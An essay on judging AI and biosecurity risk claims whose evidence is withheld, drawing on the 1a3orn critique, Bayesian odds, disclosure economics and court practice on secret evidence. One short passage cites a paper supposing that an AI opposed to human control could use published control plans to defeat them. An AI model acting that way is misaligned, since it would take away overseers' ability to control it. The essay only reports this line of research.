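# How outsiders can weigh AI risk claims backed by withheld evidence

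## Why some AI risk claims come without their evidence

Some claims that companies, governments and researchers make about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on evidence they will not publish. A developer may have tested whether its model can help someone build a weapon, or a biologist may have worked out how an attack would work. Publishing this evidence could give an attacker the method or a competitor the research. The people who make these claims still want lawmakers and the public to act on them, but anyone who doubts the conclusion has little to examine. Withheld evidence here means evidence that supports a claim but that some of the people asked to accept the claim cannot see.

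A 2023 dispute over open models shows how the difficulty arises. Open models are AI models whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download and alter. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, had argued in a policy paper that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release this way, partly because they could help people make biological weapons. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) checked the paper's citations on biological risk and concluded that none of them supported the claim well.

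1a3orn set two tests for such evidence. The "principle of substitution" requires it to show that a model supplies information people cannot easily get from textbooks, search engines or videos. The "blocker principle" requires it to show that a lack of information is what stops would-be attackers. The chief obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

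The best of the citations, in 1a3orn's judgement, led to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of those models, and Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than internet access alone would. Anthropic wrote in a blog post that the effect was probably small, but that the risk could become real within two to three years. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress much the same. Neither the blog post nor the testimony included the data, so readers could not learn how large the effect was, or whether the experts had also spent 150 hours on ordinary web searches for comparison. 1a3orn counted this as more than zero evidence, but not as a sound basis for policy.

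Outsiders could inspect the experiments in the citation trail, but these were weak evidence. The one that other policy papers cited most had students without graduate training in science ask chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate pathogens and described ways to obtain them. No second group tried the same thing with a search engine, so the result could not show that the chatbots made a difference. A later study from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, also lacked this comparison. 1a3orn wrote that, apart from the Anthropic data that nobody outside the company could see, nothing in the chain could have produced the opposite answer.

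Readers corrected parts of the essay. Several pointed out that the policy paper had not called for a ban on existing open models. But an author of the SecureBio study conceded the essay's main point about method. The author said the team had discussed a search-engine control group and decided against it, and acknowledged that without one the study did not show that current open models raise the risk. The author still expected future models to do so.

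Another SecureBio employee, commenting on *Propaganda or Science*, gave a different explanation for the thin citations. People who work on biological risk often have evidence that they think is too dangerous to share, such as a realistic way for a non-expert to make the 1918 influenza virus, so their public papers contain only part of what convinced them. The employee acknowledged that if someone misreads a secret example, outsiders can't notice the mistake. One commenter replied that an organisation seeking laws on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning and funding, and should pay trusted opponents to work through the question with it. Another doubted that relying on secret evidence was so unusual, since laws on spying and nuclear secrets often rest on what intelligence agencies know. Someone replied with the example of Iraq's weapons of mass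 destruction, which intelligence agencies had wrongly said existed.

The public evidence has improved since, but it is mixed. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found novices with AI 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In a real laboratory, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found no significant difference in how many novices completed the core workflow. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, attributed part of that null result to bad advice from the 2025 models, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, directly dispute the blocker argument and argue that the simplest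 path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The two sides still disagree, but they now have public evidence to debate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range once the forecasters had seen the laboratory results and each other's estimates.

### Terms

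A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, the steps involved, and what would stop it. The threat model at issue in 2023 consisted of an untrained person who wants to start a pandemic, the steps from choosing a pathogen to producing it, and obstacles such as the checks that some DNA suppliers run on orders. To apply 1a3orn's two principles to such a model, a reader asks whether AI helps with a given step and whether that step was the obstacle.

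An "information hazard", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects on long-term risks, summarised the literature for its staff and found that the two main things to weigh are how large an effect the information could have and how many other people know it already or soon will.

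The holder is the government, company or researcher that has the withheld evidence and relies on it. The skeptic is a person who doubts the holder's claim and wants to test it. Two more terms come from the courts. Open material is evidence that all parties see, and closed material is evidence that at least one party does not. Many people may know closed material. The experts who tested Anthropic's models in 2023 knew their findings, but the findings were closed to 1a3orn and to the members of Congress who heard the testimony.

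### Reasons for withholding

Biology researchers usually withhold evidence because it could be misused. The SecureBio team left most of the route to obtaining the influenza virus out of its paper so that nobody could follow it. This also kept readers from checking the list of steps the team had used to score its participants. But the author who responded to 1a3orn thought the omission might still allow a control group after publication, since the answers were not in print.

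AI developers also withhold evidence for commercial reasons. A description of how a company trains its models, or how much its own AI speeds up its research, is worth money to a rival even if no terrorist could use it.

Holders of evidence may also withhold it to protect their sources. An intelligence agency that publishes what it knows may reveal who told it. AI companies face a similar problem when they catch people misusing their products. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic made public in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. A full account of how a company detected such users would help others avoid detection.

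Another reason is embarrassment, since the withheld test may have been sloppy or the argument weak. This is hard to document because nobody who withholds evidence gives it as a reason. One warning that Nonlinear collected is that people in biosecurity are always tempted to point to particular risks to justify their own existence. Even so, a researcher can sincerely believe that a threat model is too dangerous to publish and also be relieved that nobody will pick it apart.

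One redaction can serve several of these purposes. When Anthropic removed evidence from a November 2026 assessment by the outside evaluator METR, it said that publication could accelerate other developers. That is a safety reason if a faster race is more dangerous, but it is also a commercial reason because those developers are Anthropic's competitors. If the removed passages happened to contain an awkward figure, the redaction would hide that too. An outsider may therefore accept that the stated reason is true without knowing whether it is the only reason or whether it would justify removing everything that is missing.

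### Alarms and reassurances

Someone who withholds evidence about AI risk can still cite it, either to raise an alarm ("the risk is high, but we cannot say why") or to reassure ("our tests show that the risk is low", with the tests left out).

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies said the disclosures did not amount to an "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA also urged those who run the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption that resists quantum computers. The next day a senior British official told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, but would not name the affected algorithms (Martin,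 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and it is unclear whether the agency had checked it independently. A bank deciding how quickly to replace its encryption had little more to go on than the tone of these announcements.

Someone who raises an alarm about AI may want a law, a grant or attention, while a company that offers reassurance usually has a product to release. The risk of misuse is also a better reason to withhold evidence for an alarm, because explaining why an attack would work partly explains how to carry it out. Reporting that a model failed a test of dangerous abilities is usually safer, although the test questions may themselves be hazardous, and publishing them would spoil the test for later models. Other things being equal, withholding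 evidence therefore needs more explanation when the claim is reassuring than when it is alarming.

Developers can publish a good part of the evidence for a reassurance when they choose to. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, the company described how it had deliberately trained its open model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and reported that the result still performed worse than o3, a closed model that it rated below its "High" risk level. A skeptic has to take the rating of o3 on trust but can attack the rest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates an open model's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited" and names the dozen open models used for comparison. This bears on 1a3orn's substitution test, since a new model adds little if equally capable ones are already free to download. (A skeptic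 could reply that by this standard each release excuses the next.)

SecureBio, whose earlier study drew much of 1a3orn's criticism, now publishes its own tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found no distinct step change in the OpenAI model's biological capability, but an early version, tested with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

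### The case for keeping threat models private

Someone who is unsure how dangerous a threat model would be in the wrong hands has a reason to wait before publishing it, because they can release it later but can't make it secret again. Computer security has a similar norm that researchers do not publicise a vulnerability until a fix exists.

Withholding information may help even if, as skeptics often argue, determined attackers could find it anyway. Not every attacker is determined or clever, and few people may have thought to look for information that anyone could look up. Nonlinear gives the example of people poisoning capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, which had long been possible before publicity about the idea led to a sudden cluster of cases. Sometimes the general idea is most of the danger and the details are comparatively easy, so publishing an outline and withholding the specifics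 may not solve the problem.

Even the reasons for secrecy can reveal something. Soviet planners could not make sense of the official economic case for the American Space Shuttle, inferred that it must have a secret purpose, and built a copy. There was apparently no such purpose, but if there had been one, their suspicion alone might have led them to it.

A more unusual reason for secrecy is that an AI might itself work against human control. *Counter-productivity and suspicion* (Stenseke, 2025) argues that such an AI could use published plans for controlling it to defeat those plans, and that open discussion of control might make humanity look threatening to it. The paper defends both arguments against objections but concludes that they don't settle whether researchers should stop discussing control openly.

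It is also unfair to honest researchers if outsiders treat every undisclosed threat model as a bluff, because those researchers must then either release something dangerous or accept damage to their reputations. Careless researchers are hurt less because they will simply publish.

### The complaint from inside biosecurity

Some of the sharpest criticism of secrecy has come from people who share the field's worries. They complain that even senior biosecurity specialists disagree about what counts as an information hazard, so newcomers cannot learn which information is hazardous, and asking can seem risky. Junior researchers end up deferring to senior ones without knowing their reasons. One researcher described a "gospel" of approved interventions, a few ideas that people regard as safe to think about, which crowd out the search for others.

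Protective equipment is a good example of the problems that withholding evidence causes. High-grade powered respirators for one per cent of the world's population would cost about $40 billion, at a low price of $500 each, and last around five years. Whether they are worth the money depends on how bad an engineered pandemic could be and where ordinary masks would fail, which are details that advocates hesitate to discuss. Advocates therefore ask governments for large sums but cannot show the reasoning behind the request, which makes officials and academics suspicious of the whole field.

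Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. In material that Nonlinear gathered, critics argue that closed projects lose the outsiders who would have spotted flaws, and start settling internal disputes by politics instead of on the merits. Secret reasoning that is more likely to be wrong would usually do less harm if published, but its holders cannot easily use this fact because they do not know which of their secrets are mistaken.

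When a risk estimate is published with its inputs, a skeptic can dispute the numbers without learning anything about how to make a virus. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing open models that significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would cause around 100,000 expected deaths a year, mostly from a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. It uses a figure of about 30 million deaths from COVID-19 and an added yearly chance of "somewhat more than 0.1%". Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives 30,000, so the total needs either an added chance nearer 0.3% or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. The estimate also depends heavily on how many even slightly competent bioterrorists exist, and it is presented as quite uncertain.

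This suggests that the two camps often have different kinds of information in mind. Secrecy is easiest to justify for methods and for ideas that few attackers have had, while critics have the strongest case for disclosing probabilities, costs and the general reasoning. Some threat models allow these to be separated neatly. For the others, a skeptic needs some way to test a claim whose basis cannot be made public.

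### Why courts are a useful comparison

In an online argument about secrecy in AI research, one participant proposed using a trusted third party. If Alice has a dangerous secret and Bob doubts her, she can show it to Carol, whom they both trust, and Carol can tell Bob how dangerous it is. But Carol may lack the expertise to judge, or may hear only Alice's side, and Bob may be unable to tell Carol what to look for.

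Courts have had to weigh claims backed by secret evidence for decades. When a government wants to deport someone as a threat to national security, its case may depend on an informer who would be in danger if the evidence were disclosed. But the person facing deportation needs to know the allegation to answer it. The judge cannot wait until the file is safe to publish, because in the meantime the person stays either in the country or in a cell. A legislature that hears a secret warning about AI is in a similar position, since waiting for the evidence to become public means letting the technology go ahead.

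The comparison with secret evidence in court is imperfect. A court can order a government to produce its file, but a skeptic of an AI risk claim usually has nobody who can order the evidence released. Much secret evidence in court also concerns what a particular person has done, while a threat model concerns what unknown people might do later. Still, courts have often had to decide cases in which one side could not see the evidence. Those cases, and lawyers' complaints about them, provide a record of which arrangements let the excluded side mount a real challenge.

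## What an assertion is worth when its evidence is hidden

When a holder of evidence makes a claim and publishes none of that evidence, outsiders still learn that the holder chose to make the claim. How much this should change their minds depends on how likely the holder would have been to say the same thing if it were false. Outsiders learn nothing about a danger from a company that would announce it whether or not it existed. If the company would almost never announce a danger without good cause, the announcement may be nearly as informative as the withheld evidence.

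Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns this into arithmetic. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Then:

new odds = old odds × P(assertion if the claim is true) / P(assertion if the claim is false)

Suppose a skeptic gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and thinks the holder of the evidence would assert it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.45 if it were false. Dividing 0.9 by 0.45 gives a likelihood ratio of 2, so the assertion doubles the skeptic's odds from 0.25 to 0.5, or a probability of 33%. With the same ratio, someone who started at 50% would move to 67%, and someone who started at 5% would move to just under 10%. These three people still disagree about the danger, but they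 can agree on the ratio, so they can argue about the holder's reliability separately from everything else.

The 0.45 doesn't necessarily mean that the holder of the evidence is dishonest. A sincere researcher who often mistakes harmless things for dangerous ones will also make many false assertions. Outsiders who can't see the evidence can't tell a mistake from a lie, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

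### Motive, track record and repetition

If the holder of the evidence has a motive to make a claim whether or not it is true, the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. If a company would call its new model safe with probability 0.95 when the model is safe and 0.85 when it is not, the ratio is about 1.1, which raises a skeptic's confidence in the claim from 20% to 22%. A claim that goes against its maker's interests can be much stronger evidence, even if such claims are rare. If a developer would admit to a serious danger in its own product with probability 0.3 when the danger is real and 0.03 when it is not, the ratio is 10, and the skeptic's confidence rises from 20% to 71%. People disagree about whether an AI company's warning about its own technology is an admission against its interests or an advertisement for how powerful the product is.

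A company can also make false reassurance likely without anyone lying. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to list ways AI developers could keep evidence of risk from being produced or shared. Besides controlling who sees the results, a firm can influence which studies are done, shape how others judge the evidence, or avoid acknowledging a risk. A firm that never tested for a danger can honestly report that it has seen no sign of it. The firm is likely to make that statement whether or not the danger exists, so the statement's likelihood ratio is near 1.

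Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make freely and that nobody can check. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of research on what firms reveal, describes Crawford and Sobel's result that cheap talk can carry some information if the speaker's and listener's interests are not too far apart. A second audience with different interests can make a speaker more credible. For example, if investors and regulators hear the same statement, an AI company has less reason to exaggerate its models' powers to impress investors, because doing so may also alarm regulators. Repeated dealings also help, because a false claim that comes to light damages the speaker's reputation.

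In principle, an outsider can estimate the ratio from a track record. Suppose an agency raised the alarm about 9 of 10 threats that were real and 6 of 20 that were not. The ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3. But an outsider who knows only that 9 of the agency's 15 alarms proved right cannot calculate the ratio, because it also depends on how often the agency investigated a possible threat and did not raise the alarm. Those cases leave the fewest public traces. Claims about catastrophes are even harder to assess this way because there are few past cases, and if people heed a warning, the harm may never arrive, which outsiders can't distinguish from a false alarm.

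Repetition adds much less than it seems to when the speakers share a source. If three organisations examine separate evidence and each assertion has a likelihood ratio of 2, the ratios multiply to 8, and a skeptic who starts at 20% moves to 67%. If two of them are only repeating what the first told them, the ratio stays at 2 and the skeptic should move only to 33%. A second organisation may also check a claim a little before repeating it. If it would repeat a true claim with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.8, it adds a factor of about 1.2, which moves the skeptic from 33% to 37%.

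Unless the British agency did its own checking, its endorsement of the December 2026 cryptographic warning showed little more than that it trusted the Americans. The policy papers that 1a3orn traced had a similar weakness, since several of them relied on one chatbot experiment. Outsiders may learn more from what the agencies did than from how many of them spoke, because telling the operators of sensitive government networks to hurry is expensive advice for an agency to give if it doubts the danger.

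### Private evidence that has already leaked into public alarm

Someone who finally sees private evidence, or a summary of it, can also count it twice. After METR published its redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, many readers concluded that very powerful AI was closer than they had thought. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) said most of them should have changed their views earlier. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) People inside the companies were already "shouting from the rooftops" that what they knew was alarming, so he asked why anyone had expected the information itself to be less alarming. He revised his own view only slightly. He thought a large revision was probably wise but showed that the reader had made a mistake beforehand.

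Someone who updates on insiders' alarm and later gives full weight to the evidence behind it counts some of that evidence twice. Suppose the full private evidence has a likelihood ratio of 6, and the insiders' public alarm, which they raise only because of that evidence, has a ratio of 2. Under the odds rule, a skeptic who starts at 20%, ignores the alarm and then sees the evidence would move to 60%. A skeptic who took the alarm seriously would move to 33% first, and then also to 60% on seeing the evidence, because only a factor of 3 remained. Multiplying the odds by the full 6 after counting the alarm would give 75%, which is too high.

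Mowshowitz's argument depends on insiders being quieter when their evidence is weaker. If the staff of AI companies would talk about imminent breakthroughs whatever the evidence, perhaps because people who believe in them are the ones who take such jobs, then their alarm had a likelihood ratio near 1 and outsiders were right to wait for METR. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while METR's central estimate was about 2. So well-informed people who took the subject seriously had not interpreted the alarm as he did. But six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, which gave outsiders a specific figure to consider as well as the insiders' tone.

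### Why silence usually counts against the silent party

Outsiders can also learn from a holder's choice not to prove a claim it could prove. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with a seller of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may not lie but may say as little as he likes. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and tells them the true number.

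Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* describes students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0 and who may choose whether to show them to an employer. If only students above 3.8 show their grades, the rest average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by showing theirs. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 benefit from showing their grades too. This process, which economists call "unraveling", continues until only the worst student has no reason to show their grades.

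Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but may not misreport them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable. Milgrom's result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer be able to detect when the salesman is withholding something.

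In these models, an unsupported assertion counts as silence. Grossman reasoned that if a seller could easily back up his statement and did not, buyers would treat him as though he had said nothing. This reasoning gives good support to hard-line skeptics of AI risk, who disregard any claim that arrives without its evidence, whenever the holder could easily publish that evidence. If a developer says its model is safe but withholds test results it could release without difficulty or harm to anyone, it should expect outsiders to assume that the results are poor.

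Grossman also considered goods, such as cars, whose quality nobody can verify but whose failure everybody can see. Sellers of these goods can offer a warranty instead of disclosing quality, and buyers can infer that quality is low if the warranty is less than full. Someone who can't publish a threat model might stake money or reputation on something observable that it predicts, though a promise to compensate people after a catastrophe would be worth little to them.

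### What changes when disclosure is costly

The result fails if publishing does enough harm. Verrecchia showed this in 1983 for firms whose disclosures help their competitors, and a version of his model fits someone who holds a threat model fairly well.

Let the severity of a threat be a number v, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The holder of the evidence knows v and wants the audience's estimate of it to be as high as possible. The holder can publish proof, which reveals v exactly, or make a bare assertion, which the audience treats as silence. The holder's payoff is the audience's estimate minus any loss from publishing. This assumes that the holder definitely has the evidence, cannot fake it, and must publish all of it or none. It also assumes that the audience knows the holder's aim and the loss from publishing, and that its estimate for silent holders matches the true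 average of v among them.

Now suppose that publishing costs a fixed 0.2, and that holders publish if their severity is above some threshold T. A holder at the threshold gets T − 0.2 from publishing and T/2, the average severity of the silent holders, from staying silent. Setting these equal gives T = 0.4. Holders above 0.4 publish, and the audience assigns silent holders a severity of 0.2. Silence still counts heavily against a holder, since the average over all threats is 0.5, but it no longer implies a severity of 0. As Richarson (2001) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure*, a higher fixed cost means a higher threshold. Here the threshold is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 0.5 it reaches 1 and nobody publishes.

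A fixed cost is a reasonable way to model legal review or the labour of writing up a test, but not an information hazard, because the worse the threat, the more harm publishing it could do. So suppose instead that the holder's loss from publishing is kv, where k is the rate at which the loss rises with severity. Publishing then leaves the holder with (1 − k)v.

If k is 0.2, unraveling works as before. Suppose the audience begins by reading silence as 0.5. Holders above 0.625 do better by publishing, and the silent ones then average about 0.31. Once the audience corrects its estimate, holders above 0.39 publish, and the silent average falls below 0.2. This continues until everyone publishes. Verrecchia found something similar in a market with two competing producers, where revealing better news costs a firm more because its rival responds to it. The firm still reveals everything if demand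 is strong enough.

If k is 0.8, the process runs the other way. Suppose the audience starts out harsh and reads silence as 0.1. Holders above 0.5 publish, and the silent ones average 0.25, so the audience raises its estimate to 0.25. But even a holder with the worst possible threat gets only 0.2 from publishing, so now nobody publishes. The silent holders are then all the holders, with an average of 0.5, and the audience has learned nothing from the silence. The switch between the two patterns happens at k = 1/2.

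In the hazardous case, where publication would do harm roughly in proportion to how serious the threat is, people with alarming evidence and people with weak evidence behave identically. This undermines the hard-line skeptic's rule, because the skeptic can't infer that a silent holder is bluffing. But the holder can't ask for any credit either, because the audience's estimate of severity stays at 0.5, where it started.

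However, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) prove in *Random Disclosure Costs* that full disclosure is a possible equilibrium whenever the cost of disclosing never exceeds the value of what the holder discloses. In this example, that is true for any k up to 1. If the audience commits to treating silence as a severity of zero, then even at k = 0.8 a holder with a severity of 0.9 will publish, because a net payoff of 0.18 is better than nothing. Bertomeu and colleagues rule this outcome out with an extra assumption about how people reason. A holder could tell the audience that everyone in this position stays silent because publishing costs too much, so the audience should treat silent holders as average. Every holder would gain if the audience accepted this, so the claim is true of everyone with a reason to make it, and a rational audience should accept it.

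Real audiences may not be so reasonable. If a legislature announced that it would give no weight to unpublished evidence, it might well get the evidence, but by pressuring the people whose evidence was most dangerous to publish. It would also get plenty from careless holders, whose k is low because they don't much mind the harm.

The same cost has a different effect when the holder wants to reassure. Suppose a developer wants the audience to believe that v is low, and publishing again costs kv with k at 0.8. Developers with safe models now have the most to gain from publishing and the least to lose. By the same steps, developers whose models have a severity below about 0.38 publish, and the audience infers a severity of about 0.69 from silence. So a level of hazard that fully excuses silence from someone raising an alarm leaves a reassuring developer under suspicion. This conclusion weakens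 if publishing would be costly even for a safe model, for example because the test questions are themselves dangerous, but with a fixed cost of 0.2 the audience would still infer a severity of 0.8 from the developer's silence.

### Silence when nobody knows whether evidence exists

Unraveling also needs the audience to know that the holder has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt the firm's earnings. One of his answers was that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), this is a common theme in later work, where full disclosure fails when the audience is unsure how much evidence there is and the sender cannot prove a lack of it.

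In the threat model example, suppose publishing is free again but half of all holders have no evidence. Smith's version of Dye's formula then gives a threshold of about 0.41. Holders with weaker evidence than that stay silent, and the audience can't tell them from holders who have none, so it reads silence as 0.41, not far below the overall average. If only one holder in ten lacks evidence, silence is more likely to mean weak evidence, and the audience reads it as 0.24.

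The two excuses for silence are closely related. Bertomeu and colleagues treat a person without evidence as one who faces an infinite cost of disclosure, which makes Dye's model a special case of uncertainty about costs. An audience that can't judge whether a threat model is hazardous faces the same kind of uncertainty. If half of all holders have hazardous evidence (k = 0.8) and stay silent, while the other half could publish at no cost, the audience again values silence at 0.41. Holders with harmless but unimpressive evidence can then stay silent and be mistaken for people with a real reason for secrecy, which is another form of the embarrassment motive.

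Outsiders can therefore learn more from silence without anyone publishing the dangerous part. One way is to find out whether the evidence exists. Smith mentions a US securities rule that requires firms to disclose that they possess certain technologies, but not the details. A similar rule for safety tests would let the public know that a developer had a result, so the developer could no longer pass for one that had never run the tests. Outsiders can also ask separately for information that carries little risk, such as a probability, a cost estimate or the number of experts who agreed. If whoever holds the evidence refuses to give even these, the hazard probably isn't the reason.

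These models are much simpler than the behaviour they describe. In the basic versions, firms reveal good news and hide bad news, but Smith points out that real managers often disclose bad news, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for candour. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' earnings forecasts and found costs that were high on average and varied widely between firms. This would explain some of the bad-news disclosures, but it also makes any one firm's silence hard to interpret. Verrecchia, who did much to create the field, warned in his survey that small changes in assumptions can reverse its predictions. The numbers 0.2 and 0.41 are therefore only illustrations, though the direction of each effect is better supported.

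### When courts infer the worst

When a party refuses to produce evidence, a court can conclude that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. This old practice is called drawing an adverse inference. International tribunals are a useful comparison because they usually cannot force a government to hand over evidence.

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, with serious loss of life. To hold Albania responsible, Britain had to show that it knew about the minefield, but any direct proof of that was probably in Albania. In the *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice refused to presume knowledge just because a state controls its own waters, and left the burden of proof on Britain. But because that control can put direct proof out of a victim's reach, the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided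 it left no reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and it would have been hard to lay mines there without lookouts on the coast noticing. The court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5.

Britain had withheld evidence too. A British naval document referred to orders known as XCU, which might have shown whether the ships' passage was as innocent as Britain maintained. The court asked for the orders, but Britain declined to produce them, citing naval secrecy. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal and relied on what the ships had done. They found, by 14 votes to 2, that the October passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

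Fifty years later the World Trade Organization (WTO) went further in a dispute over Canadian support for aircraft exports. Brazil alleged that a Canadian government agency had subsidised the sale of regional jets, and the dispute panel asked Canada for details of the financing. Canada did not supply them, although the panel had adopted procedures for protecting business secrets. The panel chose not to hold this against Canada, and Brazil appealed. In the WTO's *Canada – Measures Affecting the Export of Civilian Aircraft* (1999), the Appellate Body ruled that governments have a duty to answer such requests and that a panel may draw adverse inferences if they refuse. It described these inferences as ordinary reasoning from the facts, not as a punishment. It let the panel's decision stand because the panel had not abused its discretion, but added that it might well have drawn the inference itself.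 Canada, which had won the point, later drew other members' attention to this part of the ruling in a statement, Government of Canada's *Dispute Settlement*.

Neither tribunal treated refusal as proof, and the odds rule explains why. The weight of a refusal depends on how much more likely the party would be to refuse if the material were damaging than if it were harmless. A navy routinely keeps its orders secret. If it would refuse with probability 0.9 either way, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the refusal leaves the odds unchanged. An exporter with a protected way to show its contracts has less reason to refuse if they are harmless. If it would refuse with probability 0.8 when the contracts were damaging and 0.2 when they were not, the refusal multiplies the odds that the contracts are damaging by 4.

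In both cases the tribunal made a specific request to a party that appeared to have the material, which removes most of the doubt that Dye described. The offer of confidentiality in the Canadian dispute also made disclosure less risky. A skeptic who demands on social media that an AI company publish everything has neither made a specific request nor offered confidentiality, so the company's failure to respond is weak evidence. A legislative committee that named a document and offered to read it in private would learn more from a refusal. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, partly so that members could read the unredacted METR report. Even if the subpoena failed, outsiders could interpret the refusal.

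### What it is worth to survive a test

If the holder agrees to let somebody examine the evidence, outsiders may learn only that the examiner found no fault. The odds rule puts a value on this as well. Let d be the probability that the test finds a fault in an unsound claim, and f the probability that it wrongly finds one in a sound claim. A sound claim survives with probability 1 − f and an unsound one with probability 1 − d, so survival multiplies the odds that the claim is sound by:

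(1 − f) / (1 − d)

A thorough test might have a d of 0.8 and an f of 0.1. The ratio is then 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which moves a skeptic from 20% to 53%. If d is only 0.2, perhaps because the examiner had one afternoon and no relevant training, the ratio is about 1.1 and the skeptic moves to 22%. A test that could not have gone against the holder has a d of zero and adds nothing. The chatbot experiments that 1a3orn criticised were tests of this kind.

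Passing a test can multiply the odds that a claim is sound by at most 1/(1 − d), where d is the share of unsound claims the examiner catches, even if the examiner never faults a sound one. To multiply the odds by 10, the examiner must catch at least nine in ten unsound claims. Few reviewers of secret evidence could show that they catch that many, though the holder of the evidence could check by giving them files with planted errors and counting how many they caught. Failing a test often shifts the odds more than passing it. In the searching test above, a reported fault divides the odds by 8 and lowers the skeptic's probability that the claim is sound from 20% to 3%.

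The ratios from several tests multiply, as they do for several witnesses, but only to the extent that the tests are independent. Two independent examinations, each with a ratio of 4.5, would bring the skeptic to about 84%, but if the second examiner works from the first one's summary, the second examination adds almost nothing. Outsiders also need to know how many tests there were. Suppose a holder quietly commissions ten reviews, each with d at 0.8, and announces one that found no fault. An unsound claim has an 89% chance of passing at least one of the ten, so the announcement has a ratio of only about 1.1.

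The formula concerns whether the holder's case is sound, which is a slightly different question from whether the danger is real. An examiner may refute a bad argument for a true conclusion, so a skeptic who hears of the refutation should move back towards what the other evidence supports. Outsiders usually can't measure d, so they have to judge it from who the examiner was, what the holder let that person see, how long the work took, and whether anyone involved wanted to find a fault. Courts' procedures for secret evidence differ on all of these points.

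## Judges who read the secret file alone

The simplest way to examine withheld evidence is to show it to a judge and nobody else. The judge may need to decide whether the material has to stay secret, or what it proves about the dispute. A ruling on secrecy often depends on ordinary questions, such as who already knows the secret and what an enemy could do with it. To rule on what the file proves, the judge has to find out whether it is accurate and complete. Courts usually rely on the opposing side to check this, but here the opposing side has not seen the file.

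### Public interest immunity in Britain

British courts keep sensitive documents out of a case under a rule called public interest immunity. After the submarine *Thetis* sank on its trials in 1939, killing 99 men, relatives sued the builders and asked for the plans. The Admiralty objected, and in 1942 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that judges had to accept a minister's objection if it was in the proper form. The Lords abandoned that position in 1968 and ruled that judges could read the documents and overrule the minister.

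In the 1994 case *Wiley*, the House of Lords refused to treat all files on complaints against the police as secret just because of their category. A judge now weighs the harm of disclosing a document against the harm to justice of withholding it. In a later case, the campaign groups JUSTICE and Liberty stressed that likely damage to the public interest justifies withholding evidence only if it outweighs the need for that evidence.

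If the government's claim succeeds, neither side may use the document, and the court must decide the dispute as if the document did not exist, whichever side it would have helped. This keeps the parties equal and discourages the government from withholding too much, because it can't win with evidence it has hidden. An AI developer under the same rule could keep its test results private but could not then cite them to show that its model was safe.

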